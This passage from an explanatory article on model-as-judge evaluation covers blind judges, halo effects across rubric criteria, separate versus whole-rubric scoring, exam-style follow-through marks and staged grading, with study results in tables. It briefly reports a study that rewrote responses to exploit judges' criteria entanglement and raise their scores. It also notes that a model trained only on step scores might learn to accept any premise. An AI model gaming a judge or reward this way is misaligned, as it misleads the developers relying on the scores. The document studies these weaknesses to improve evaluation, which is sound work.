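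When the notes contained a plausible false answer, Haiku's score fell to 0.328, well below its score with no notes, while Llama's was 0.358, slightly above its no-notes score. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Llama was so poor at answering the questions without notes that false ones could hardly make it worse. Adding three irrelevant documents to the right material made little difference to either model's score.

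The models may still be partly at fault for these figures. A model given irrelevant notes could have replied that they didn't contain the answer, and a model that invents an answer has reasoned badly. The scoring can't separate sensible refusals from invented answers because it counts both as wrong.

Kumar and colleagues recommend grading the material as well as the output. When they tried to grade the material automatically, the grades roughly ranked the conditions from bad notes to good ones, but barely predicted which questions a model would get wrong once it had all the material. Such grades might help explain why a batch of answers is poor, but they aren't accurate enough to justify excusing any single answer.

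### Acting on a blind judge's complaints

In many products, a model revises its work after reading a judge's complaints. Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when the source is hidden from that judge. A model revised each of its responses once, and a program, not a judge, scored the revisions. In one control condition, the model was told to revise but received no complaints. In the other, it received an accurate report from the scoring program.

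| Share correct after one revision | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from the blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Complaints from the informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Accurate report from the program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The instruction-following test checked 1,664 requirements, such as a word limit or a required format, in 1,080 responses. After reading the blind judge's complaints, the models fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 they had met. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The blind judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the models broke the other 146 as a side effect of changes elsewhere. On a subset of 300 responses, two more rounds of complaints reduced the share of requirements met from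 73% to 71% and then 68%.

The drop from 84% to 70% is larger than most developers would see, because that judge couldn't see the instruction at all. In a follow-up on a subset, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on format, length and so on, as if these were in a hidden system prompt. Revising in response to its complaints still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points, while revising without complaints raised it by about 6.

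The question-answering test is more realistic, since the judge saw the question and lacked only the source. The judge's complaints lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%, but a bare instruction to revise also lowered it, to 74%. Most of the loss may come from making a model reconsider answers that were already right. On arithmetic, the bare instruction lowered accuracy far more than the blind judge's complaints did.

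Seeing the material wasn't enough to make a judge's feedback useful either. Informed feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly lowered the arithmetic score. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, informed feedback improved scores on all three tasks, while blind feedback again lowered all three. *MulFeRL* (2026) independently found that feedback with a wrong verdict consistently made revised answers worse.

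### Criteria that a blind judge can score

Whether it is safe to hide the source from a judge depends on where the evidence for an error lies. Before scoring their results, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by how much of the evidence was outside the output. On average, seeing the source raised the share of errors the judge found by 21 percentage points when the evidence was entirely outside the output, and lowered it by 10 when the evidence was entirely within it. This pattern depends partly on the translations from English into German and Russian, where seeing the source made the judge miss 7 to 11 percentage points more of the errors. The pattern weakens when those translations are excluded.

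*Lost in the Source Language* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that seeing the source text sometimes made judges of translations less accurate, apparently because they were poor at comparing languages. Gain and colleagues reply that this weakness should be fixed, because a judge can assess fluency from the translation alone but needs the source to check whether the meaning has survived. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves unclear whose proposal it was. A translation that specifies Mohan's proposal may read well, but a judge needs the source to see that the translator added this detail.

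Applied to the criteria in this field, the same test gives these results:

| Criterion | Safe to score blind? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Yes | All the evidence is in the text |
| Whether the steps follow from each other | In principle | The judge can take the starting figures as given |
| Faithfulness or groundedness | No | The judge has nothing to compare the text with |
| Completeness | No | The judge can't see what the answer left out |
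| Whether a refusal was right | No | A false refusal looks like an honest one |
| Correctness | Only with a reference, and only if there is one right answer | The judge otherwise relies on its own knowledge |

Even the first row needs a caution, because hiding the source can leave a false claim visible in the text. This happened in the Czech study with the judges that scored fluency without the data.

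Reasoning quality spans several rows because a blind judge can check the bridge sums but not whether the model invented the limit. The judge must still see the steps. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge could tell a faulty AI agent run from a sound one with the same final reply only if it saw the steps. When the fault had changed the reply, seeing the steps made no measurable difference. In the same study, changing only the form of the judge's task moved the share of faults it caught by up to 54 percentage points, so a fair test of blinding has to keep the instructions fixed.

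There is little evidence that judges can check steps without seeing the source. Kumar and colleagues never scored individual steps. Their closest test was in arithmetic, where the blind judge saw a worked solution without the problem. When it reported an error, it was right only 14% of the time. About 12% of the solutions were wrong, so flagging solutions at random would have been almost as accurate. Seeing the problem raised the figure only to 20%, which suggests that this judge was bad at checking arithmetic. A stronger judge might be able to check steps blind, but some grader would still have to compare the starting figures with the sheet.

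## Scoring criteria together or one at a time

Blinding hides material from the judge. With a rubric, the judge can instead see everything and score the context separately from the reasoning. For the bridge sheet with the false limit, a judge could then give 1 out of 5 for "quality of the documents" and 5 for "reasoning", and the error would lower only the first score.

This works only if the judge keeps the two scores separate, which Gemini 1.5 Flash didn't fully do in the *ConQRet* experiment. The experiment could detect one score affecting the other because the researchers had changed the documents themselves. Most research on halo effects between criteria starts from finished marks for essays or chatbot answers. The studies in this section never paired a mark for context with a mark for reasoning, so they show only how well judges separate criteria in general.

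### Finding halo in finished marks

The simplest way to measure the halo effect is to correlate the scores on two criteria across many outputs. As with human ratings, this correlation can't show whether the grader let one quality influence its score for another or whether the good qualities really do occur together, which is called "true halo".

A better measure removes quality first. The researcher estimates the mark that each output deserves, subtracts it from the judge's mark and correlates what is left over, the *residuals*. The study of trainee teachers took experts' marks as its measure of quality. Another method, the *many-facet Rasch model*, estimates quality from the marks of all the raters together. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used this version on twelve judges that marked essays:

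log(*P*ₖ ÷ *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *α* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*ₖ

- *P*ₖ is the chance that the judge gives the mark *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ the chance of the next mark down.
- *θ* is the quality of the essay.
- *α* is the severity of the judge.
- *δ* is the difficulty of the criterion.
- *ρ* is an adjustment for the repetition, because each judge marked every essay several times.
- *τ*ₖ is the difficulty of the step from *k* − 1 to *k* on the marking scale.

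Suppose an output has a quality of 1.2, the judge's severity is 0.4, the criterion's difficulty is 0.3, the repetition makes no difference, and the step from 4 to 5 has a difficulty of 0.5. The right-hand side is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0 − 0.5 = 0, so a 4 and a 5 are equally likely. If the judge's severity is 1.4 instead, the right-hand side is −1, and a 5 is about 0.37 times as likely as a 4.

The researcher calculates an expected mark from these chances. Suppose it is 3.5 for both "use of documents" and "reasoning" on each of two outputs. If the judge gives the first output 5 and 5 and the second 2 and 2, the residuals are +1.5 on both criteria for the first output and −1.5 on both for the second. They rise and fall together even though the expected marks already account for quality, which suggests that a single impression of each output influenced both of its marks.

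The method can't detect a bias that all the raters share, which matters when grading models. If every judge gives extra marks to outputs based on a tidy sheet, those marks raise the quality estimate, *θ*, and don't show up in the residuals, which reveal only the impressions that one rater has and the others lack. The method can also mistake a real pattern for halo, because it gives each essay a single quality. If a child is good at both spelling and grammar but weak at everything else, that pattern stays in the residuals and looks like halo.

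### Five criteria that move as one

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) used the simple measure in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had put to chatbots. A judge compares each model's answer with one from a baseline model. Four judges scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict, all in one pass. Their instructions were not to mix the criteria.

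Averaged over the judges, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could not meaningfully tell the criteria apart. Like the correlations in Thorndike's officer ratings, these correlations look too high and too even, since one would expect completeness and conciseness to conflict at least sometimes.

However, the study didn't control for real differences in quality between the models or compare the judges with people. The judges, which included GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are also old.

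Another of the study's results is evidence against the idea that one general impression produced every mark, since the overall verdicts would then have closely followed the scores on the five criteria. Those scores explained about 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts, but only about 29% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, and 10–13% with its reasoning turned off. DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts must have depended on something other than its criterion scores, or varied a good deal by chance.

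### Strict judges and human markers

Sunkavalli's audit, an August 2026 preprint, is much more careful about quality. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting any data. Twelve judges then marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times each, on five criteria worth 1,000 points in total. Eleven of the judges also marked 1,400 English essays.

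The judges differed widely in severity. On the same essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them, a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the judges' averages spread over 15–33% of the scale, while the two trained people who marked each set differed by about 1%. Yet all twelve judges' marks for the Portuguese essays correlated with the human marks at between .47 and .56, so a developer who looked only at correlations would have thought the judges interchangeable.

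A difference in how strictly judges grade can easily be mistaken for an effect of context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. If a firm tidied its documents in the same month as it upgraded its judge, it could attribute a drop in scores to the documents when the cause was the stricter judge.

Severity differs from halo, however, because a judge that takes a point off every mark leaves the correlations between criteria unchanged. Sunkavalli found that these correlations were .48 to .79 in each judge's raw marks and .15 to .49 in the residuals. Much of the apparent halo was therefore quality that the criteria shared.

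Whether judges show more halo than people is harder to say. The planned comparison set the judges' residuals for the Portuguese essays against those of trained people who had marked two sets of English essays. The judges' average was .26 and the people's .15, which just exceeded the margin that Sunkavalli had chosen in advance. But the essays, languages and criteria all differed, so Sunkavalli had eleven judges mark the same two sets of English essays on the same traits as the people. The result reversed:

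| Residual halo | First set of essays | Second set of essays |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, range | .07 to .36 | .27 to .58 |
| Judges, median | .19 | .37 |
| The two human markers | .36 and .47 | .53 and .59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more affected human marker. Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence of an excess but leaves the question open, partly because the check was planned only after the first result was known.

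The human figures in the table may also be too high. The human markers' residual halo was between .00 and .26 when the calculation included only them, but the same marks produced .36 to .59 when it also included the judges. With eleven judges and two people, the estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the judges' opinion. A person who likes an essay more than the judges do will be above the expected mark on every trait, and this disagreement will add to their measured halo. The check is therefore good evidence against trusting the first comparison, but weak evidence that judges are less prone to halo than people.

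### How both findings can be true

A correlation of 0.93 between criteria can occur with a little halo effect or a lot. The table splits the variation in a judge's marks for two criteria into three hypothetical sources that are independent of each other.

| | Little halo | Strong halo |
|---|---|---|
| Real quality that both criteria share | 91% | 63% |
| The judge's general impression | 2% | 30% |
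| The criterion itself, and chance | 7% | 7% |
| Correlation between the marks | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Correlation after removing quality | 0.22 | 0.81 |

The raw correlation is the sum of the first two rows, so it can't show how much comes from each. Removing quality leaves only the last two sources, and the correlation is then 2 ÷ 9 (.22) in one case and 30 ÷ 37 (.81) in the other. The judges on Arena-Hard Auto could have been in either case. The essay judges' median of .19 on the first set is close to the left-hand column, which is consistent with a very high raw correlation.

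"No excess over human raters" is also a modest claim, because human markers let spelling affect their marks for argument and vocabulary affect their marks for coherence. A judge could match them and still be a poor choice for separating context from reasoning.

### Exploiting the overlap between criteria

In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to provoke the effect instead of inferring it from correlations. *Criteria entanglement* is their name for a judge's tendency to give similar scores on several criteria even when a response is plainly weaker on some of them. They had a language model rewrite responses to exploit this tendency while keeping their meaning, then counted how often the score rose by more than a set amount. The table compares this with the same count for unaltered responses.

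| Judge | Creative writing, unaltered | Creative writing, altered | Role-playing, unaltered | Role-playing, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 29% | 15% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 22% | 4% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% | 38% | 15% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 34% | 13% | 21% |

In creative writing, the alterations raised the count for every judge, by 14 to 26 percentage points. The effect was smaller in role-playing, where GPT-4o-mini showed none. Li and colleagues think this is because the judges scored each role-playing criterion independently. That is plausible, but the role-playing judges also deducted points for specific faults, and the two tasks had different thresholds for counting an alteration as successful.

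The evidence for entanglement is indirect. A higher score after rewriting doesn't prove that the score on one criterion raised the score on another, because the rewriting may have improved some responses.

The study also tested giving the judges a reference answer. This raised the accuracy of all six by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points on ordinary pairs of responses, but lowered it by 0.2 to 4.5 points on pairs where the team had altered the weaker response to exploit the reference.

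### One criterion per call

When a judge scores a whole rubric at once, the marks it has already written are part of the text from which it produces the next one. Asking for each mark in a separate call removes that influence, but the judge can still form the same general impression each time it reads the output. Even when the judge is asked only about reasoning, its input may still include the false bridge sheet.

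Sunkavalli tested whether scoring each criterion in its own call reduces halo, using six cheap judges and 125 of the Portuguese essays. The median residual halo dropped from .31 to .16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. The test was exploratory and was added after the main study. Some of the reduction may be noise, since separate calls vary independently by chance, which weakens any correlation between their scores. Less similar scores are also not necessarily more accurate.

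*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the best evidence on accuracy. Three current judges gave about 5,000 verdicts on essays, chemistry answers, medical advice, dialogues and other texts, once with a single criterion per call and once with the whole rubric. With three judges and nine groups of texts, there were 27 comparisons, of which only four showed a clear difference in agreement with human labels. The whole rubric was better in two and separate calls in the other two. In 16 of the remaining 23, the results were close enough to rule out a gap of more than 5 points.

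| Judge | Gain in accuracy from the whole rubric (percentage points) | The same without learner essays | Cost of separate calls, relative to the whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 | −0.5 | 1.8 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 | −0.7 | 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 | +1.2 | 1.2 times |

Scoring each criterion in a separate call therefore cost more and brought no general gain in accuracy. The cost at most roughly doubled, even though the texts averaged about five criteria each and so needed about five times as many calls. DeepSeek's figure is less reliable because an intermediary sent its two runs to suppliers that charged different prices.

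The learner essays account for most of the whole rubric's advantage. With the whole rubric, Luna's accuracy on them rose from 13% to 31% on syntax and from 12% to 26% on vocabulary, but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. Luna was far too strict on these essays overall when it scored one criterion at a time, and somewhat less strict when it saw the whole rubric. Seeing the criteria together may have created a halo effect that pulled its marks towards a common level. This would improve accuracy on the criteria where Luna had been furthest off and reduce it on the one where it had been most accurate, with a net gain on average.

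This is possible because the study measured agreement with human labels and did not measure halo. If the people who supplied the labels let their view of one trait affect their rating of another, a judge that does the same will agree with them more often. The two runs were also eight days apart, and the models offered under the same names may have changed in between. Luna gave a different verdict in 24% of cases, but 14% of its verdicts changed in a smaller test that only repeated the same whole-rubric request.

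The study mainly examined the *decision model*, a kind of classifier that reads a whole rubric and returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. One such model, Jev, gave all its verdicts for about six cents. The three judges cost 16 to 182 times as much when they scored the whole rubric at once, and 29 to 325 times as much when they scored each criterion in a separate call. In 27 accuracy comparisons with the judges using separate calls, Jev was clearly better in four, clearly worse in four, and not clearly different in the rest.

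However, Jev and the judges made the same mistakes. On the texts with graded scales, Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the errors Jev was most confident about. The judges repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time with separate calls and 97% with the whole rubric. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to repeat it about half the time. Separating the criteria didn't remove the cause of these shared errors.

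### Splitting one score into parts

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of using a rubric:

- *Single rubric*: the judge gets the whole rubric in one call.
- *Metaprompting*: a language model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- *List of items*: the judge checks one required element per call, and a program adds up the points.
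- *Criteria decomposition*: a language model breaks the rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- *Prompt optimization*: a program called DSPy adjusts the instructions automatically to reduce errors on practice examples.

In the list of items, each criterion gets its own call. The team tried this on 48 biology answers, each with 1 to 22 required elements, and on 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA online. The table shows the average distance from the experts' scores as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

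| Judge | Biology, single rubric | Biology, list of items | DNA orders, single rubric | DNA orders, list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |

On the biology answers, the list helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, although only Haiku's improvement was large for such a small test. On the DNA orders, the list did worse with every model. Dev and colleagues used criteria decomposition on two tests, essays and harmful requests, and on both it also had larger errors than the single rubric for all five models. They recommend the single rubric by default, and the list only for small models or long lists of requirements.

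The cost comparison included only human graders, who were over a thousand times as expensive as GPT-4.1 with a single rubric. But the list needs up to 22 calls for one biology answer, while the single rubric needs one. None of the judges were reasoning models, and current judges may do better with either method.

These results are limited evidence about halo, because the list splits a single score into facts that an answer should contain, whereas "documents" and "reasoning" are different qualities of the same answer. They do suggest that separation is useful when a weaker judge has many things to check and may lose track of some. Li and colleagues found a similar limit. Judges that scored role-playing dialogues on all criteria at once reported at most about 15 faults, even when a dialogue contained 20. Scoring one criterion at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or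 two faults in dialogues that had none.

For a rubric with only a few lines, the case for separate calls depends on what the scores are for. A developer who wants to know whether a weak output needs better documents or a better model needs two distinct scores, and may find halving the halo effect worth the extra cost. A developer who only wants to rank models has less reason to pay for separate calls. When Feuer and colleagues had the criteria scored separately, the scores changed dramatically but the ranking of the models held.

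### Verdicts that should have changed

A judge may fail to apply a criterion even when it is given only one. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 500 medical conversations, each paired with one criterion from a rubric written by clinicians. A language model wrote one reply to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it. The judge correctly reversed its verdict between the two replies in only 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs.

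The team then kept the reply the same and reversed the criterion. The judge changed its verdict for 16.8% of the replies by one model and 32.2% of those by another. A classifier given only the criterion could also predict the judge's verdicts better than chance. Some criteria are easier to meet than others, and a classifier can learn which, so this result is less worrying than it sounds.

The judge in these tests was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Bagaria and colleagues say limited model capacity doesn't explain their findings, but they tested no stronger judge. In the experiment with swapped reference answers, GPT-5 followed the reference almost every time, while GPT-4o often did not, so a current judge might do much better here. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the paired replies and the reversed criteria. The team checked them by hand, but some replies may still have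 missed their target, in which case the judge was right not to change its verdict.

The method is more useful than the percentages because any developer can repeat it on the judge they plan to use. They can give the judge the bridge answer that adds the 5-tonne load, then the same answer without the load, and check whether the reasoning mark falls. They can then restore the load, change the limit from 20 to 30 tonnes in both the sheet and the answer, and check whether the reasoning mark is the same as for the original answer.

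## Marking the method apart from the figures it was given

In mathematics exams, a pupil who gets the first part of a question wrong but uses that answer correctly in the second part can still earn marks for the second. Examiners call this *follow through* or *error carried forward*. With a similar rule for model outputs, a judge could score reasoning from false context while still seeing that context, which it needs as evidence.

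### One question, three pupils

AQA's *Marking guidance* (2024), which an English examination board wrote for teachers, explains the main kinds of mark:

- *M* is for a correct method, one that could lead to a correct answer.
- *A* is for an accurate result that follows from a correct method.
- *B* is for a correct fact or value, whatever the method.
- *ft*, for follow through, is for correct working after a mistake in an earlier step.

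In one example, the pupil has to find a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiply it by a second one with rows 2, 0 and −1, 5. The correct first matrix has rows 12, 6 and 3, 0. The top-left value of the product comes from the top row of the first matrix and the left column of the second: 12 × 2 + 6 × (−1) = 18. The pupil earns the B mark for the first matrix, the M mark for at least two correct values in the multiplication, and the A mark for a fully correct product.

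| | First matrix | Product | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 12, 6 / 3, 0 | 18, 30 / 6, 0 | B1 M1 A1 |
| Pupil 1 | 12, 6 / 3, 0 | 18, 30 / 5, 8 | B1 M1 A0 |
| Pupil 2 | 12, 0 / 6, 2 | 24, 0 / 10, 10 | B0 M1 A1ft |
| Pupil 3 | 12, 3 / 0, 6 | 21, 15 / −6, 5 | B0 M1 A0ft |

None of the four values in pupil 2's product matches the correct answer, so an examiner who only compared the two would give no marks. AQA's examiner redoes the multiplication with the pupil's own matrix, starting with 12 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 24, and finds no errors. Pupil 3 also started from a wrong matrix but then got the last value wrong; it should be 30.

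Pupils 1 and 2 both score 2 out of 3, but they have opposite faults. The separate letters show which fault each pupil has, and a developer needs the same distinction to decide whether to fix the documents or the model.

A method mark, however, measures only part of reasoning. In another of AQA's examples, a pupil miscopies 12.5 as 15.2 and then writes 15.2 × 3/5 = 25.33, although the product is 9.12. The pupil still gets the method mark for choosing the right calculation, but anyone scoring a model's reasoning would want to count the arithmetic error.

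The comparison with model outputs also fails at the first mark. Pupil 2 loses the B mark for their own mistake, but the haulage model didn't mistype the bridge sheet. It is more like a pupil whose question paper has a misprint, so it should lose no marks for the false limit.

### Where examiners stop following through

The Scottish examination board SQA's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024) requires markers to mark all the working after an error, but to give credit only if the work is still about as difficult as intended. False context, like an error in the working, can make a task easier. If the bridge sheet gave the limit as 15 tonnes, the lorry would be over it even when empty, and the model could answer no without adding the load.

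In a "Show that" question, the exam paper states the result, so a pupil can force the working to reach it. SQA normally withholds the last mark from a pupil who makes an error in such a question. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) were equally strict with solutions written by language models, giving zero when a model forced a correct final value out of flawed steps.

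The International Baccalaureate, a school diploma, has a third limit. Under its *Mathematics applications and interpretation paper 2 TZ2 SL markscheme*, a pupil gets no mark for a final answer if an earlier error has led to an impossible value, such as a probability above 1. Even if every later step was correct, the pupil should have noticed that something was wrong.

### How reliably graders apply the rule

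There is little direct evidence about human markers. Suto, Bramley and Black (2010), in *The interrelations of features of questions, mark schemes and examinee responses*, studied 2,025 examination answers with officially agreed marks. Markers' agreement with those marks depended partly on how many marks were available and how complex the marking seemed. Follow through adds complexity because the marker has to rework the answer from a wrong figure, but the paper's abstract gives no separate result for it.

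More is known about model judges, which can be too generous with follow-through credit. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had judges mark 224 answers by high-school pupils using a step-by-step rubric. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least 2 points on 64 answers. In 26 of these, the disagreement was over how serious an error was, and Gemini often gave follow-through credit for logic that wasn't there. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two human marks were identical for 82% of them and never 2 points apart. This suggests people can apply this kind of rubric consistently, although the 82% covers all kinds of answers, not just those with carried errors.

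Gemini did better on solutions written by language models, where its share of large disagreements was 12.8%, compared with 28.7%. Donaldson and colleagues also found that newer judges agreed with human markers much more closely than older ones, but were still poor at giving partial credit for flawed work.

Some errors should rule out all credit. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that defines its central object wrongly and then applies Hall's theorem, a result about pairing off the members of two groups. The paper treats 0 as the right mark, because applying the theorem to a wrongly defined object is meaningless. Judges that added up credit line by line missed this. A majority vote over repeated runs wouldn't have helped, since the runs gave similar marks. Follow-through credit suits a wrong figure better than a wrong definition, because the later steps still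 make sense when only a figure is wrong.

Judges can also be too harsh. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a proof could lose several checkpoints for a single conceptual error and also receive a general deduction for the same error as a major one. Partly correct proofs could end up with 0 out of 7.

*SoK* (2026), a paper on grading legal answers, proposes preventing double counting by having the rubric specify, for each criterion, whether the grader should compare the answer with the correct law or with the student's own earlier decision.

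Examination boards have also considered having different examiners mark different questions. Ofqual's *Review of Literature on Item-level Marking Research* (2014), from England's examinations regulator, suggests that marking questions separately could stop an examiner's impression of one answer from affecting the mark for an unrelated one. But where follow through applies, the same examiner needs to see the linked parts of a question, because someone who sees only the second part can't tell whether a strange figure came from the first.

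### Two scores for a model's output

A rubric for model outputs can combine the follow-through rule with the International Baccalaureate's test for absurd results. It would have two scores, with instructions such as these:

- *Steps (0 to 5)*: Treat the context as true, even if you know that it is false. Judge whether the model read it accurately and whether each step follows from it and from the model's earlier results. Count each error once.
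- *Doubt (0 to 2)*: Consider only what the model could have known. Give 2 if it questioned what it had good reason to question and nothing else, 1 if it noticed a problem but ignored it, and 0 if it missed a clear problem or raised a false alarm.

The table applies them to the bridge, with invented scores.

| Limit on the sheet | What the model does | Steps | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tonnes (false) | Compares 23 with 30 and answers yes | 5 | 2 |
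| 30 tonnes (false) | Forgets the load, compares 18 with 30 and answers yes | 3 | 2 |
| 2,000 tonnes (false) | Compares 23 with 2,000 and answers yes | 5 | 0 |
| 2,000 tonnes (false) | Does the same, but warns that the limit looks like a typing error | 5 | 2 |
| 20 tonnes (true) | Answers no, but warns that the limit looks like a typing error | 5 | 0 |

The first score alone would rate the models in the first and third rows as equally good, even though one accepted a plausible figure it had no way to check and the other accepted a limit that no ordinary road bridge could have. Lowering the steps score in the third row would record this difference, but the score would then not distinguish a model that accepts figures too readily from one that leaves out the load.

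The second score matters even more when a developer uses the scores in training, because a model rewarded only for its steps might learn to accept any premise. The last row guards against the opposite habit of doubting everything.

Graders should also use the doubt score to penalize a model that ignores a contradiction in its context or answers when the context is insufficient.

Graders will probably agree less about whether a model should have doubted the figures it was given than about whether its steps were sound. For example, they may disagree about whether it should have recognized that a dose of a rare drug was unusual. A developer can reduce this disagreement by listing the problems a careful reader should notice in each test item.

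### What a current rubric leaves out

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* already does part of this with a rubric that marks the selected answer and the reasoning separately. Judges must base the reasoning mark on the quality of the reasoning, not simply on whether the answer is correct, and may give a low mark to poor reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

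The reverse rule is weaker. An incorrect answer may get "a moderate reasoning score" if the reasoning is largely logical but contains a critical mistake. This treats every wrong answer as the result of a reasoning mistake. That is mostly reasonable for the study's multiple-choice questions, which came without documents, but it would deny the haulage model full marks. The rubric also penalizes "invalid assumptions" without distinguishing those a model invents from those it was given in its context.

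Small changes would adapt it:

| Current rule | Version for outputs based on supplied context |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer may get a moderate reasoning mark | A wrong answer may get full marks if it follows from the context |
| Penalize invalid assumptions | Penalize assumptions that the context doesn't support |
| Penalize hallucinated facts | Penalize facts that the model made up, but not false ones in the context |

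The order of the judge's output is another weakness. The judge writes the correct answer first, then a summary comparing all the models, then each model's correctness mark, and finally its reasoning mark. Deciding which models were right before marking their reasoning invites outcome bias. The study didn't test whether the order or the wording affects the reasoning marks.

### Locking the evidence before the score

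In *staged grading*, the judge first writes down evidence for each criterion and gives scores only afterwards. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a version with three stages:

1. The judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and supports each note with a passage from the document or the summaries. It gives no verdict.
2. The notes are now locked, so the judge can't change them. It scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes.
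3. It combines the scores into a verdict and justifies that verdict from the notes.

The judges compared pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither should have won. Labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older kind of program. The judges gave a verdict with the labels swapped, then a second one after the team revealed the true labels. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

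| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria listed, no locked notes | Locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

Listing the criteria made almost no difference, while locking the notes prevented most changes of verdict. This may be partly because judges with locked notes usually declared a tie, the right verdict for two equivalent summaries, which left less to revise. But judges given only the criteria also declared ties in 71% to 84% of cases when they saw no labels, and still changed most of their verdicts after the reveal.

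The result is less impressive than it looks because a judge limited to its old notes has little room to change its verdict. It shows that these judges mostly kept to their notes, but not that the notes were unbiased. The published prompt includes the labels beside the summaries, so the labels could have influenced the notes. The judges were also small, and they did not score reasoning. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only summaries and report no confidence intervals.

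Locking therefore protects a score mainly from information the judge sees later, so the order in which a developer reveals information matters. In the bridge example, the judge could first see the sheet and the model's steps, but not the true limit. It would record where each figure came from and whether each step followed, then score the steps.

The judge should also give the doubt score before it is shown the true limit. A judge that has already been shown that the sheet is wrong may score the model as if it should have caught the error, just as the students in Baron and Hershey's experiment thought worse of a physician when the patient had died. The developer would reveal the reference answer only at the end, for the correctness score.

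With locking, a judge that misses a flaw while writing its notes can't correct the score when the reference answer exposes it. Locking also can't prevent a halo effect from the sheet itself, because the judge sees the sheet while writing the notes. If an official stamp makes the steps look more careful, the notes will reflect that impression. Finding out whether this happens requires an experiment.

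### The same reasoning with two contexts

The *paired-context test* measures how much the context alone changes a score for reasoning. It works like this:

1. Collect outputs with written reasoning and keep every word fixed.
2. Prepare a good and a poor context for each output, chosen so that the steps are equally valid with both.
3. Have the judge score the reasoning once with each context, in separate calls and in random order.
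4. Subtract the score with the poor context from the score with the good one, and average the differences over all outputs.

If the judge ignores the quality of the context, the average will be close to zero. A positive average means that the judge gives higher marks for the same reasoning when the context is good.

The number of pairs depends on how much the differences vary. If their standard deviation is *s* and there are *n* pairs, the standard error of the average is *s* ÷ √*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance and 0.84 for the 80% chance). Solving for *n* gives

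*n* = (2.8 × *s* ÷ *d*)²

With a standard deviation of 1 point and an effect of 0.2 points, the number of pairs needed is (2.8 × 1 ÷ 0.2)² = 14² = 196, or 392 scores. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes four times as many pairs, 784. If the standard deviation is 0.5, 49 pairs are enough to detect an effect of 0.2. A small trial run can provide an estimate of the standard deviation.

If the 196 differences average 0.25, with a standard error of 1 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.07, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.39. The pairs should come from different questions, because scoring 14 outputs 14 times each would give little evidence about other outputs.

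### Which texts suit the test

The second step is the hardest. If the limit in the output is 30 tonnes, the experimenter can't simply replace the sheet with one that gives 20, because the output would then look like a misreading of its source and a lower score would be fair.

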